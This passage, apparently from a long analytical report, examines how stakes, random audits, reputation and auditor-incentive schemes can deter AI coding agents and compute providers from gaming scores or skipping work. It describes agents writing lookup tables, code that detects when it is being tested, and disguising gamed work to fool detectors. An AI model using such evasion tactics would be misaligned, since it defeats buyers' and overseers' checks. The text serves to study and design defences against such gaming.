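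Very rare audits backed by very large stakes can be too expensive, even if audits are perfect and operators are wealthy, because idle capital costs money. Suppose an audit costs 20 and is always right, and k is 0.01. Auditing a tenth of jobs costs 2 per job, and the stake of 50 adds 0.5. Auditing one job in a hundred costs only 0.2 per job, but the stake rises to 590 and adds 5.9. If the job is worth 10 to the buyer, that is more than the 4 that buyer and seller have to share. The total cost is lowest when the detection probability is the square root of kc/20, or about 0.055. The stake is then about 100, and the total cost is 2.1 per job.

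Some gains are larger than any stake a market could reasonably require. If the coding agent stakes 50 and holds 500 of a client's money, it can steal the 500 and lose at most 60, so theft is profitable even if detection is certain. To prevent this, the market would need to limit how much client money an agent can hold or require a stake that rises with that amount.

Many small gains can also add up to more than the stake. Suppose an operator uses a single deposit of 50 to back 20 jobs at once, and each gamed job has a one in ten chance of detection. Gaming all 20 saves the operator 120. It has about an 88% chance of losing the deposit, but can lose it only once, so it expects to lose about 44 from the deposit and 20 in withheld pay, which leaves it about 56 better off. A stake just large enough to deter gaming on one job does little to deter it when the same stake covers 20, which is why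 the calculation for the busy agent above required a separate stake for every open job.

Partial slashing weakens later penalties in a similar way. If the market takes half the remaining stake for each finding, a stake of 65 falls to 32.5 after the first, and the second penalty is only about 16. The market can require the operator to top up the deposit, or it can take a larger share from operators with suspicious histories, as *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) proposes.

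### A simulation with learning agents

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, a preprint, combine staking, random audits and reputation in a system for sharing revenue from AI-generated images. The system has to pay people who supplied data, models and prompts, and it relies on compute providers to run the training honestly. A provider can save money by skipping part of the computation. Their condition for deterring this is

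S/R > (1/γ) × (δη/p − βΔV/R − 1).

R is the pay for the task, η is the cost of honest work as a share of the pay, and δ is the share of that cost which cheating saves. When an audit exposes cheating, the provider loses its pay, a share γ of its stake, and, through damage to its reputation, future income worth βΔV today. If the market slashes the whole stake and reputation has no effect, the formula reduces to p(w + S) ≥ c. In that case, the coding agent's stake must be at least five times the pay, since η is 0.6, δ is 1 and p is 0.1. The formula leaves out mistaken slashing and the cost of capital.

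Lost future income can replace some of the stake, but Shi and colleagues overstate how easily. They claim that cheating is unprofitable even with a low stake once the future loss, βΔV, is at least as large as the cost that cheating saves, which is 6 for the coding agent. But an agent suffers this loss only if an audit catches it. When p is 0.1, their formula requires a future loss of 50 to deter cheating without a stake.

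The paper calculates the required stake for 50,000 sampled sets of values, in which costs average about 60% of the pay and cheating saves an average of about 80% of the cost. At an audit probability of 0.1, the required stake averaged 3.8 times the pay, and a stake of about 5.1 times the pay was enough in 95% of cases. The paper recommends seven times the pay and describes this as safe in more than 99.9% of cases, but elsewhere it gives a figure of about 96% for the same stake and audit probability.

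They also report an "ungovernable threshold" at an audit probability of 0.05, below which even a stake of 15 times the pay failed to reach 99% safety. However, the simulation tested no larger stakes, and under the formula a large enough stake would work at any audit probability above zero. The threshold therefore applies only to a market where operators cannot post more than 15 times their pay.

They then tested whether agents would learn to be honest. Each of 100 simulated agents kept running estimates of what honesty and cheating earn. It usually chose the action with the higher estimate and sometimes chose at random. After each of 500 rounds, it moved the estimate for the action it had taken a tenth of the way towards what that action had just earned. This method is called Q-learning, and the agents were simple programs, not language models.

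| Rules | Share of honest choices at the end |
|---|---|
| No audits, slashing or reputation | 1.2% |
| Every job audited, full slashing | 98.8% |
| 10% of jobs audited, full slashing | 89.1% |
| 10% of jobs audited, full slashing, reputation | 95.7% |

The top two rows are probably as extreme as this simulation could produce. In the last round, agents still chose at random about 2.4% of the time. If half of those random choices went against the agent's preference, 98.8% of all choices would be honest if every agent preferred honesty, and 1.2% would be if every agent preferred cheating. By the same reasoning, about 90 of the 100 agents ended up preferring honesty with stakes alone, and about 97 with reputation added.

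Shi and colleagues estimate that reputation had the same effect as raising the audit rate from 10% to about 14%. Auditing every job worked slightly better than combining stakes and reputation, but cost ten times as much. They assume that a cheating agent cannot escape its reputation by opening a new account.

The missing 10% under stakes alone could have two explanations. The stake, whose size the paper doesn't state for this test, may have been too small for some agents. Or the agents may have gone unaudited long enough to learn that cheating was worthwhile. An agent that cheats earns more by cheating nine times out of ten. After 20 rounds of cheating without an audit, which happens about 12% of the time, its estimate of what cheating earns retains only about 12% of the effect of any earlier penalty. The deterrence condition assumes that an agent knows the odds, so an agent that learns them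 from its own results may need a larger stake or more frequent audits.

### An experiment with staked advertising claims

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, tested stakes in an online market with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. They report that deceptive selling occurred and that staked claims limited it. An unsigned draft from April 2025, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces*, gives the design and effect sizes of what appears to be the same experiment, with 250 buyers and 5,208 rounds.

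The draft describes a preregistered experiment with participants in the United States. Half shopped in a market with seller ratings, and the other half in one that also had "truth warrants", which are deposits backing a claim about quality. Each person played up to seven rounds, choosing up to three of seven products per round from automated sellers. Every advertisement claimed high quality. In the warrant market, a seller could add a deposit of 8 to its claim, and a buyer who received a low-quality product could pay a small fee to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. The software checked challenges against the product's true quality, so the verdicts were never wrong.

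A high-quality product cost the seller 6 to make and was worth 14 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost 2 and was worth 6. Both sold for 10 without a warrant and 12 with one.

| Seller's choice | Profit if the product sells |
|---|---|
| Low quality advertised as high, no warrant | 8 |
| High quality, with warrant | 6 |
| High quality, no warrant | 4 |
| Low quality advertised as high, with warrant, buyer challenges | 2 |

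A seller who loses a challenge keeps the price and forfeits only the deposit. Lying about a warranted product saves 4 in production costs, so a deposit of 8 deters it if buyers challenge at least half of the false claims. The draft proposes a stricter rule that the deposit must exceed the price minus the cost of a low-quality product, which is 10 at the warranted price. This rule ensures that a seller who gets caught loses money on the sale, but deterrence only requires lying to earn less than honesty.

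Warrants were voluntary, though, and sellers profited most per sale by lying without posting one. These sellers had no deposit to lose, so the scheme could discourage lying only if buyers avoided products without warrants.

Buyers avoided products without a warrant. In the draft's statistical model of the warrant market, a product from a seller with a net rating of zero sold about 0.49 units per round with a warrant and 0.19 without one. A similar product in the ratings market sold about 0.37. A seller's first warranted sale also came about 3.3 rounds earlier than the first sale of an unwarranted product in the same market, and about 1.8 rounds earlier than a first sale in the ratings market.

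A warrant raised sales by 0.31 units, and each extra point of net rating raised them by 0.16. The draft's claim that warrants were nearly twice as effective as reputation therefore holds only for a one-point difference in rating. A two-point lead would have raised sales slightly more than a warrant did. The warrant figure may also include the effect of a good record, since the only seller described as routinely using warrants was always honest, and the model doesn't account separately for that seller's history of warranted claims.

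We can roughly estimate an unrated seller's earnings from the sales figures, counting the production cost of unsold goods. In the ratings market, a liar would make about 1.7 per round and an honest seller would lose about 2.3. In the warrant market, an honest seller with a warrant and a liar without one would each lose about 0.1. Even if buyers challenged every sale, a liar with a warrant would also roughly break even, because its unsold goods cost so little to produce. Warrants removed the advantage of lying, but on these averages they didn't make honesty clearly more profitable.

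Buyers were worse off in the warrant market, and total sales were 11.4% lower. The draft attributes this partly to the higher price of warranted products, since buyers had the same budget in both markets and could afford about a sixth fewer items at a price of 12 than at 10. Some buyers also challenged true claims, hoping to collect the deposit, and lost their fee. A human jury would probably have upheld some of those challenges at honest sellers' expense.

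*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Mehta and colleagues in which language models did the selling, but in the *Truth Warrants* draft the sellers followed fixed scripts. One always cheated, another was honest until the last round, and a third behaved well for two rounds and then sold low-quality goods until somebody bought one. The draft reports fewer false claims in the warrant market but gives no statistical test of the difference. Because the sellers could not choose whether to cheat, the results are better evidence of how human buyers respond to a stake than of whether a stake deters sellers.

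## Audits and whether the threat is credible

A market can choose its audit rate, but it cannot set the detection probability, p, directly. That also depends on the share of audited gamed jobs that auditors recognise (sensitivity) and the share of those that they trace to the right agent (attribution). With an audit rate of a quarter, a sensitivity of a half and an attribution rate of four in five,

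p = 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10.

Raising any one of these numbers by 10% raises p by 10%, but some can rise further than others. Auditing every job would raise p to 0.4, while perfect sensitivity would raise it to 0.2 and perfect attribution to only 0.125.

The cheapest way to reach a given p may be to run a weak audit often. Suppose hidden tests cost 1 per job and detect half of the gamed jobs, while an expert review costs 20 and detects them all. If attribution is equally reliable for both, a p of 0.10 takes either tests on 25% of jobs, at an average of 0.25 per job, or reviews on 12.5%, at 2.50. The tests cost a tenth as much, but their 50% detection rate is an average over different ways of gaming. If they catch every lookup table and miss every program that detects when it is being tested, an agent that knows this will write the second kind of program. Its p is then zero however often the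 market runs the tests, so the market still needs some expert reviews.

When several agents work on one job or share an account, it is hard to tell which one gamed the score. If the market punishes nobody as a result, p falls. If it punishes the wrong agent, p still falls and the false-positive rate, q, rises.

### Checking only some reports

Economists study audits of private information under the name costly state verification, after Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In his model, an investor has to pay to find out how much a borrower's project has earned. All payments accepted without a check must be the same amount, because otherwise the borrower would report whichever unchecked figure required the smallest payment. Townsend showed that the best contracts resemble ordinary debt when each possible report is either always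 checked or never checked. The borrower pays a fixed sum when earnings are high enough, and the investor checks only when the borrower claims that they are not.

In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989), Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that when the person reporting dislikes risk, the best policy is generally to audit at random instead of with certainty, and to reward people whose reports turn out to be true.

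Checking every report is wasteful, as a simple loan shows. Suppose a project earns either 100 or 40, and the borrower owes the investor 50 but hands over everything if the project earns only 40. A borrower who earns 100 keeps 50 by reporting it truthfully and 60 by claiming to have earned 40. If the investor checks low reports with probability p and takes everything when a check exposes a lie, lying earns the borrower 60 × (1 − p) on average. Checking one low report in six reduces that to 50, so a risk-neutral borrower no longer gains by lying.

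The investor can skip auditing reports of high earnings, because nobody lies in order to pay more. An agent market cannot narrow its audits this way, because honest and dishonest coding agents both report that the job is complete. It has to spread its audits over all jobs or look for other signs of gaming, such as complaints.

Both results also assume that investors carry out the checks they promised. If the contract works, every check confirms what the borrower reported, and the investor would save money by skipping it.

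### The inspection game

Game theorists analyse this temptation as an inspection game, in which the auditor makes no binding promise and decides job by job whether to audit. Suppose for now that an audit always exposes gaming. The coding agent has a stake of 50 and receives 10 for a job, so w + S = 60. An audit costs the auditor 1, and catching a gamed job is worth 20 to the auditor.

| | Agent works honestly | Agent games the score |
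|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks | Agent 4, auditor −1 | Agent −50, auditor 19 |
| Auditor does not check | Agent 4, auditor 0 | Agent 10, auditor 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the auditor checks some jobs, chosen at random, and the agent games some at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two choices. If the auditor never checked, the agent would game every job, which would make checking worthwhile. But if the auditor then checked every job, the agent would work honestly and checking would waste money, so the auditor would stop.

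The agent is indifferent between gaming and honest work when the auditor checks 6/60, or 10%, of jobs, because the expected loss from an audit then equals the 6 it saves by gaming. The auditor is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the agent games 1/20, or 5%, of jobs, because the expected value of a catch then equals the cost of an audit.

If the market raises the stake from 50 to 110, w + S becomes 120. The agent is then indifferent between gaming and working honestly at an audit rate of 5%, so the auditor checks half as often and saves money. Gaming stays at 5%, because that rate depends only on the auditor's own costs and rewards. The share of jobs that are gamed and never audited rises slightly, from 4.5% to 4.75%.

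Reducing gaming requires making audits more worthwhile for the auditor. Halving their cost would cut gaming to 2.5%. More accurate audits help for the same reason. If audits lead to a penalty for only 40% of the gamed jobs they check, as with the sensitivity and attribution above, the auditor has to check 25% of jobs to keep the agent indifferent between gaming and honest work, and the agent games 12.5% of them. The stake matters again if the auditor receives part of it. If the auditor gets half of the 50 stake, a catch is worth 45 and gaming falls to about 2.2%, but the auditor then also profits from convicting honest agents.

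An auditor does much better by committing in advance. If the market commits to auditing a random 11% of jobs, gaming is no longer profitable and the coding agent stops. The audits cost 0.11 per job. Suppose each catch saves the buyer a loss of 20. Without commitment, gaming and audits together then cost the buyer's side an average of 1 per job, about nine times as much.

A promise to audit may not be enough, because after years of clean audits it becomes tempting to cut the audit budget. A market can make the promise harder to break by collecting the money for audits in advance, paying auditors for each check whether or not they find anything, and letting software choose which jobs to audit. An operator with thousands of jobs can also check the promised audit rate by counting how many of its jobs the market audited.

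### Proof of Sampling

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, a preprint, propose a protocol that builds this commitment into software. They designed it for networks where anyone can sell computing, such as running a language model on request. As in *TAO*, the worry is a server that secretly runs a cheaper model, here one with 13 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Each round has up to four steps:

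1. The network picks a server at random, called the asserter, which runs the computation and submits its result.
2. With a preset probability p, the protocol issues a challenge. Otherwise the asserter collects its reward and the round ends.
3. After a challenge, the protocol picks one or more other servers at random as validators. They repeat the computation without seeing the asserter's result.
4. If all the results match, the asserter and the validators collect their rewards. If not, arbitration decides who was honest. Honest servers receive their rewards, and each dishonest one loses a stake, S.

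The asserter must submit its result before anyone knows which validator will check it, which makes it hard to arrange for the validator to give a matching false answer. But some validators may already be the asserter's allies. Let r be the share of the network that the asserter's group controls, R the reward for either role, and C the cost of the computation. Cheating costs nothing, and each challenge uses one validator. The audit rate p is the probability of a challenge, not of detection.

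An honest asserter earns R − C. With probability pr, the challenge goes to an ally, which copies the answer and earns the group another R. The group's expected profit from honesty is therefore

R − C + prR.

An asserter that cheats earns R if no challenge comes. If an ally receives the challenge, it confirms the false result and the group earns 2R. If an outsider receives it, the asserter loses S. The expected profit from cheating is

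(1 − p)R + 2prR − p(1 − r)S.

Honesty pays more when the first expression exceeds the second, which simplifies to

p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S)).

This is the earlier stake formula with a detection probability of p(1 − r), since only outsiders expose the cheat. For the coding agent, C is 6 and R + S is 60, so the protocol has to challenge more than 10% of jobs if nobody colludes. That threshold rises to 12.5% if the colluding group controls a fifth of the network, and to 20% if it controls half. If the group controls 90% or more, even challenging every job is not enough.

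More validators make collusion harder, because the colluding group escapes only if every validator is an ally. With two validators and r at 0.2, the challenge rate required by the general version of the condition falls to just over 10%. But each challenge then takes two repeat computations, so at this level of collusion the network does about 0.20 of them per job, compared with 0.125 with one validator.

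Zhang and Wang compare their protocol, Proof of Sampling, with another inspection game, in which validators check results only when they expect to profit. In their example, the stake is 150 times the cost of the computation, and a validator that exposes fraud gains 100 times that cost. Their formulas imply that validators check about 0.66% of results and servers cheat on about 0.99%, and that almost all of the cheating goes undetected. Proof of Sampling stops the cheating by challenging 0.735% of results, even if a tenth of the network colludes. The two systems check about equally often, so nearly all of the improvement comes from committing to the checks.

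The protocol requires results that any honest server can reproduce exactly. Zhang and Wang therefore give every server the same random seed and replace standard arithmetic, whose rounding can differ between machines. They also assume that a dishonest result never matches the result of a server outside the group. This is doubtful in their own example, because two servers that separately switch to the same smaller model, with the same seed, would return identical answers and pass the challenge.

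Arbitration also has to be reliable. In the version for AI services, all the servers vote when two results differ, and a result counts as valid if at least two thirds support it. Zhang and Wang assume that an honest server can never lose its stake through this vote, so their condition doesn't include a false-positive rate.

Like the reruns in *TAO*, these challenges expose skipped work but not poor quality. Suppose the coding agent runs the model it promised, and the model writes a lookup table like the one Zhao and colleagues found. A validator that reruns the model with the same inputs and seed will get the same table, so the agent keeps its stake. Validators could instead rerun the buyer's tests, which would catch an agent that lied about its score, but the lookup table would still pass those visible tests. Hidden tests might expose it, but the protocol requires the computation and its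 inputs to be disclosed to the whole network, including the sellers.

### Light audits and full challenges in EigenAI

In *EigenAI* (2026), Alves, Stephens and colleagues describe a service they developed that runs language models and lets outsiders verify the output. A provider posts a stake, runs each request, and publishes an encrypted record with a signed receipt. For a fixed period afterwards, anyone can request a light audit or file a full challenge.

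In a light audit, a small random group of verifiers reruns the request. This costs little, but it cannot lead to slashing. In a full challenge, a committee reruns the request inside secure hardware and votes on whether the output matches byte for byte. The committee is chosen at random, with more weight for verifiers with larger stakes. The provider keeps its stake if at least two thirds of the committee confirm a match. Otherwise it loses the stake, and the challenger and the verifiers each receive part of it.

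A light audit therefore deters cheating only if someone who finds a mismatch goes on to file a full challenge. Alves and colleagues count both kinds of check towards the probability of a challenge, π, and conclude that cheating loses money when

(1 − π)G − πS < 0,

where G is the most a provider can gain by cheating. The condition implies that π must exceed G/(G + S), but they give the threshold elsewhere as G/S. For a gain of 10 and a stake of 50, the first is about 17% and the second 20%. The gap hardly matters when the stake is very large, but neither figure helps unless somebody makes sure that challenges happen that often.

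Alves and colleagues leave audit frequencies to the platform's governance process and suggest that usage fees might pay small bounties for light audits. A funded schedule of random audits would commit the platform to auditing. Without one, challengers would earn money only by finding fraud, so they would check less as fraud became rare, like the auditor in the inspection game.

The service has stronger evidence that its output is reproducible. In the developers' tests, all 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of graphics chip produced identical output, and the changes that made this possible slowed the model by only about 1.8%. Output from two different types of chip never matched exactly, so verifiers need the same hardware as the provider. Faulty memory also caused mismatches until the developers switched on error correction, so a hardware fault could make an honest provider look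 fraudulent.

EigenAI does not yet record calls to outside tools in a form that verifiers can replay. A coding agent constantly runs programs and fetches files, so the service can verify only part of its work.

### Spreading a limited audit budget

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, and participants can inflate the measures that determine their rewards. In the preprint *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Jeong and Oh (2025) consider where to spend an audit budget that cannot cover everyone. They ask whether a given budget can push every participant's gain from gaming below a set limit. They classify this problem as NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves all large cases quickly.

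Their practical alternative is a greedy rule, which repeatedly chooses the audit that removes the most gaming per unit of cost. If additional audits bring diminishing returns, they claim, the rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reduction. This guarantee holds when all audits cost the same, but it can fail when costs differ. Suppose the budget is 10, one audit costs 1 and removes 2 units of gaming, and another costs 10 and removes 10 units. The rule picks the first because it removes more per unit of cost, which leaves too little budget for the second and achieves only a fifth of the possible reduction. A standard fix is to use either the greedy selection or the single most useful audit, whichever removes more gaming, although the guarantee is then below 63%.

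The assumption of diminishing returns may also be wrong where audits deter gaming only above a threshold rate. Suppose ten coding agents each do 100 jobs, the market has the budget for 50 audits, and every audit of a gamed job exposes the gaming. Each agent has 60 at stake and needs an audit rate of 10% to deter it. If the market spreads the audits evenly, it checks only 5% of each agent's jobs, and all ten game. If it concentrates the audits on five agents, it checks 10% of their jobs and can deter half of the gaming with the same budget.

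The market would have to tell those five agents that they are the ones it audits. An agent that knows only that it has a 50% chance of being among the five expects an audit rate of 5%, so it games its score. The market could instead spread the audits evenly and raise each stake to 110, which would deter all ten agents if they could afford the stake.

### When exclusion is the only penalty

Some organisations cannot fine anyone or hold a deposit, so their harshest penalty is to exclude a cheat from future business. Exclusion costs an agent less as its remaining time in the market shrinks. Suppose the coding agent has no stake, keeps its pay even if an audit exposes it, and would make 4 on each later job. Gaming earns it an extra 6 now, and exclusion costs it 4 for every job still to come. If audits always expose gaming, an audit rate of 1% is enough with 150 jobs to come, but the rate has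 to be 10% with 15 to come. On the last job, exclusion costs the agent nothing, so no audit rate deters it.

*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) analyses a related problem. Its examples include food banks and shared computers at non-profit organisations. In each of T rounds, a planner gives a resource to whichever of K agents reports the highest value for it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner can then pay to learn the winner's true value but cannot take the resource back. If this shows that the winner exaggerated, that agent loses all future rounds.

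The simplest rule audits every winner with the same probability, p. Over T rounds with K agents, it uses pT audits on average, and the total value lost through misallocation is at most K(K − 1)/p. With two agents, 10,000 rounds and p at 0.1, the rule uses an average of 1,000 audits and the loss is at most 20. It audits more than necessary early on, when agents have too much to lose to risk exclusion, and too little near the end.

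Dai and colleagues therefore make the audit probability inversely proportional to what the winner can still expect to gain. Suppose each of the two agents expects to gain 0.25 per round. The planner audits a winner with a probability of 0.04% when 10,000 rounds are left, 4% when 100 are left, and 100% when four are left. With fewer than four left, even certain exclusion is too weak to deter exaggeration, and the planner has to accept some of it. The schedule takes about 36 audits in total, instead of 1,000.

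That calculation assumes that the planner knows what each agent expects to gain. In the full version of the rule, the planner doesn't know this, so it estimates how often each agent should win and asks all the agents whether the estimate is wrong. If the estimate for an agent is too high, the planner audits that agent too rarely, and its rivals have a reason to object because they would lose out to its exaggerations. If the estimate is too low, the planner audits the agent too often, and the agent itself will object.

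The full version needs a wider safety margin. If each agent wins half the time and the winner's value is never below 0.5, it audits every win in the last 80 rounds and about 470 wins overall, not counting extra audits while it forms its estimates. The value lost is at most 4. The number of audits grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so ten times as many rounds would add only about 180 audits. However, the guarantee applies to one equilibrium, and Dai and colleagues do not show that agents would settle on it.

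They also assume that the planner commits to the audit rule. Most agents in their equilibrium tell the truth, so a planner who could break the promise would again be tempted to skip the audits to save their cost.

The guarantee still holds under one kind of imperfect audit, in which every agent can inflate the audit's result by up to the same fixed amount. All of them then exaggerate by that amount, so the resource still goes to the agent that values it most. If some agents were better than others at fooling auditors, the resource might instead go to the one that fools them best.

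### Agents that adapt to the detector

The calculations so far treat sensitivity as fixed, but agents can learn what auditors look for. If they disguise gamed jobs so well that sensitivity falls from 0.5 to 0.1, p falls from 0.10 to 0.02. The coding agent's pay and stake would then have to total 300 instead of 60.

The preprint *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) analyses a similar response among people who write with a language model. A detector flags any text in which one measurable attribute, such as the frequency of words like "delve", exceeds a threshold. Writers decide how much of the work to give to the model and how much to edit the result, and they are penalised if the detector flags it.

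Such a detector can provably lead some people to use the model more. Suppose a model's draft gives a writer a benefit of 3.5 in saved time and better arguments, but its stylistic quirks lower the quality by 4 more than the quirks in the writer's own draft do. Without a detector, the writer works alone. If a detector would flag both drafts and the penalty is severe, the writer has to remove the quirks from whichever draft they use. If cleaning up the model's draft takes only 3 more in effort than cleaning up the writer's own, the model's draft becomes the better choice. A harsher penalty doesn't change this, because the detector doesn't flag the edited text.

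The same could happen with a coding agent. If an auditor searches for long tables of stored answers, agents might break the tables up or disguise them as ordinary code. Once an agent has paid for a tool that does this, it can game another job at little extra cost.

The auditor might even mistake the result for success, because in the model the attribute the detector measures never rises when the detector comes into use, even if the behavior it was meant to reveal becomes more common. Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for signs of this in abstracts of computer science preprints from 2013 to 2025. They took the 100 words whose frequency had changed most in each of nine overlapping three-year periods. Far more words of style, rather than topic, rose and then fell in 2022–2025 than in any earlier period. Writers may have been avoiding words that readers associate with language models, but the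 researchers note that newer models may simply use those words less.

Detection can also lower quality, even when it penalises a bad attribute. In the model, some writers respond by using the language model less, and their work loses more from weaker arguments than it gains from fewer quirks. A coding agent might likewise avoid using stored tables to speed up a program, even where they are sensible, because they could lead to a false accusation.

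These effects depend on how easily people can change what the detector measures. If editing is impossible, the detector never increases use of the language model, though it can still reduce quality. This favours audits that test what the code does over audits that look for suspicious patterns, because code that passes a broad and unpredictable set of tests is likely to work. The analysis also assumes that writers know the detector's exact threshold, but a market could keep the threshold secret or vary it.

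Random private tests can serve the same purpose. In Kim and colleagues' model, basing a share π of the reward on private tests reduces the gain from gaming to about (1 − π)² of its original size. If these tests decide 30% of the reward, the gain falls by about half, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter gaming. The formula assumes that participants cannot game the private tests. An agent that sees which of its jobs failed can gradually work out what the tests contain, so the market has to keep paying for new ones.

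## Who checks the auditors

Auditors who are paid for each check, whatever they find, have no reason to accuse honest agents, but they also have no reason to inspect the work, because they collect the same fee for approving a job without opening it.

Loi Luu and colleagues called this the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015), a paper about Ethereum. At the time, computers called miners competed to add the next batch of transactions to the blockchain and were supposed to check the programs in one another's batches. Checking earned nothing and took computing time, so a miner that skipped it got a head start on the next batch.

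Suppose a market pays an auditor 2 to review one of the coding agent's jobs, and a careful review costs the auditor 1. A careful auditor makes 1, while an auditor who approves the job without reading it makes 2. The market could fine auditors for approving gamed jobs, but only when someone later discovers the gaming. If agents game 5% of jobs and a fifth of those are discovered, the fine has to be at least 100 to make reviewing worthwhile. If agents game only 1% of jobs, it has to be at least 500, and if they game none, no fine is large enough.

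Shelby, a storage network designed by Aptos Labs and Jump Crypto, faces the same problem. Its members rent out disk space and regularly ask one another for proof that they still hold the data. In their preprint *Rationally Analyzing SHELBY*, Crystal, Goren and Kominers (2025) asked what would happen if the network relied on these peer audits alone. They found only one equilibrium in which members don't randomise, and in it everyone stores nothing, checks nothing and reports that everyone else passed.

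Part of the problem is that Shelby pays auditors only for reporting a pass, so an auditor who found data missing would forgo payment by reporting it. A flat fee would remove that bias, but auditors would still have no reason to check the data.

### Paying auditors to agree

A common remedy is to give the same job to several auditors, pay those who agree with the majority and slash those who don't. Suppose each auditor earns 2 for agreeing and loses 4 for disagreeing, a review still costs 1, and 5% of jobs are gamed. If all the other auditors review carefully and without mistakes, an auditor who does the same nets 1 per job. One who approves everything unread agrees with them 95% of the time and nets an average of 1.7. The slash has to rise to 18 before careful work pays equally well.

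If the other auditors approve everything unread, an auditor who does the same earns 2 per job. One who reviews the jobs and honestly reports the gamed ones earns 0.7 with a slash of 4, and nothing with a slash of 18. The larger slash makes careful review worthwhile when the others are careful, but it also penalizes honest dissent more when they are not. At a slash of 18 or more, it is an equilibrium for all auditors to review carefully and also for all of them to approve everything unread, and they earn twice as much in the second case.

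Paying auditors simply for agreeing can also discourage them from reporting problems when audits are unreliable. Suppose 10% of jobs are gamed, and a careful review flags 60% of the gamed jobs and 10% of the honest ones. An auditor who finds a problem should expect a second careful auditor to find one only 30% of the time. If pay depends on matching the second auditor's report, the first auditor is more likely to be paid for calling the job clean.

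*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser, offers a way round this, called peer prediction. The market treats each report as a forecast of what another auditor will report. In the example, a report of gaming becomes a forecast that the other auditor will report gaming with probability 30%. A clean report lowers that probability to about 12%, which is the right figure for an auditor who found nothing. The market then pays for the forecast's accuracy using a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people the best average result when they forecast what they really believe.

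One such rule deducts an amount proportional to the squared error of the forecast. To make a review that costs 1 worthwhile, the deductions in this example have to be at least as large as these:

| Auditor's report | Deduction if the other reports a clean job | Deduction if the other reports gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.3 | 164 |
| Gamed | 19.3 | 105 |

A careful, truthful auditor loses an average of about 26.4 per job to deductions, so the market has to pay a fixed fee of about 27.5 to cover the deductions and the work. The auditor also needs a stake large enough to absorb the occasional deduction of 164.

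Truthful reporting is an equilibrium under several conditions. The market has to know how common gaming is and how accurate reviews are, and the auditors have to share those beliefs. What one auditor finds must change what it expects the other to report. Auditors must care only about their average earnings, and the deductions must be large enough to make reviewing worth the effort. This last condition gets harder to meet as deterrence succeeds. If only 1% of jobs are gamed, a flagged job is almost always a false alarm, so one auditor's finding barely helps predict the other's, and the deductions have to be about 64 times larger.

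Even when all these conditions hold, reporting every job as clean is also an equilibrium. If the other auditor always reports a clean job, the best forecast is the 12% one, whatever the review would have shown. Each auditor then does no work and loses only 3.3 per job, for a profit of about 24, whereas truthful auditors roughly break even. Peer prediction therefore doesn't lead auditors to become honest, though it makes honesty stable once they all are.

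### Reputation-weighted slashing in TRUST

*TRUST*, a preprint (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), proposes paying auditors for agreement in a network that checks the reasoning language models write out before they answer. The system splits this reasoning into segments and sends each to a panel of programs, language models or people. Auditors commit to their votes in coded form before anyone reveals a vote, so they can't copy one another.

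Each human auditor has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which rises after a correct vote and falls after an incorrect one. The system slashes an incorrect vote with probability

p_min + (p_max − p_min)(1 − r),

so auditors with poor records face a higher risk. An auditor earns R for a correct vote and loses P when slashed. If it makes mistakes at a rate of ε, its expected pay per segment is

(1 − ε)R − ε × P × (probability of slashing).

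In the worked example, R is 6, P is 8, the probability of slashing ranges from 0.2 to 0.5, and honest people err 30% of the time. An honest auditor then makes 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 × 0.5 = 3.0 per segment, while a malicious one that always votes incorrectly loses 4.0. The 3.0 figure uses the highest probability of slashing, which applies to an auditor with no reputation. With a perfect reputation, the same auditor would make 3.72. Neither figure includes the cost of reading the segment.

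The preprint also estimates that 70–85% of segments are sound. If 85% are sound and panels always reach the right verdict, an auditor who approves everything unread is correct 85% of the time, compared with 70% for an honest one. The blind approver earns at least 4.5 per segment for no work. Huang and colleagues recognise that blind approval can pay, but only expect it to last until the auditor's reputation collapses. Under their formula, however, reputation settles near the share of correct votes, so the blind approver would end up with a better reputation than the honest auditor. Raising the penalty would hurt the honest auditor more, because it is wrong twice as often.

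Panels can be wrong, yet a later version of *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines an incorrect vote as one that disagrees with the consensus. In tests on 200 annotated samples, the system was right 72.4% of the time, so an auditor who disagrees may well be correct. In a separate example, five people judge a segment, and at least four must approve it for it to pass. Each honest person errs 30% of the time, and one in ten people is malicious. The preprint puts the chance that a sound segment passes at 84.7%, but its own formula gives about 39%.

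These panels reward a different kind of blind vote. If the consensus means the panel's verdict, all five auditors have equal stakes and 85% of segments are sound, the strategies compare as follows:

| Auditor's strategy | Agreement if panels are always right | Agreement on the panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| Review honestly, with 30% errors | 70% | 64% |
| Approve everything unread | 85% | 47% |
| Reject everything unread | 15% | 86% |

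On the panel of five, an auditor earns the most by rejecting everything, because sound segments so often fail to get four approvals. In both columns, an auditor can earn more by guessing how the panel will vote than by reading the segment. Hiding votes until everyone has committed stops auditors from copying each other's votes, but they can still all settle on the same guess.

### How heavily to slash disagreement

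*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests different penalties for a similar scheme. Its system, SIGIL, is a registry for "skills", packages of instructions and tools that agents load to do particular jobs. At least five auditors vote on whether a skill is safe, and votes from auditors with better reputations count more. Auditors who agree with the result earn a reward, while those who disagree lose the full reward multiplied by a number called the slash coefficient.

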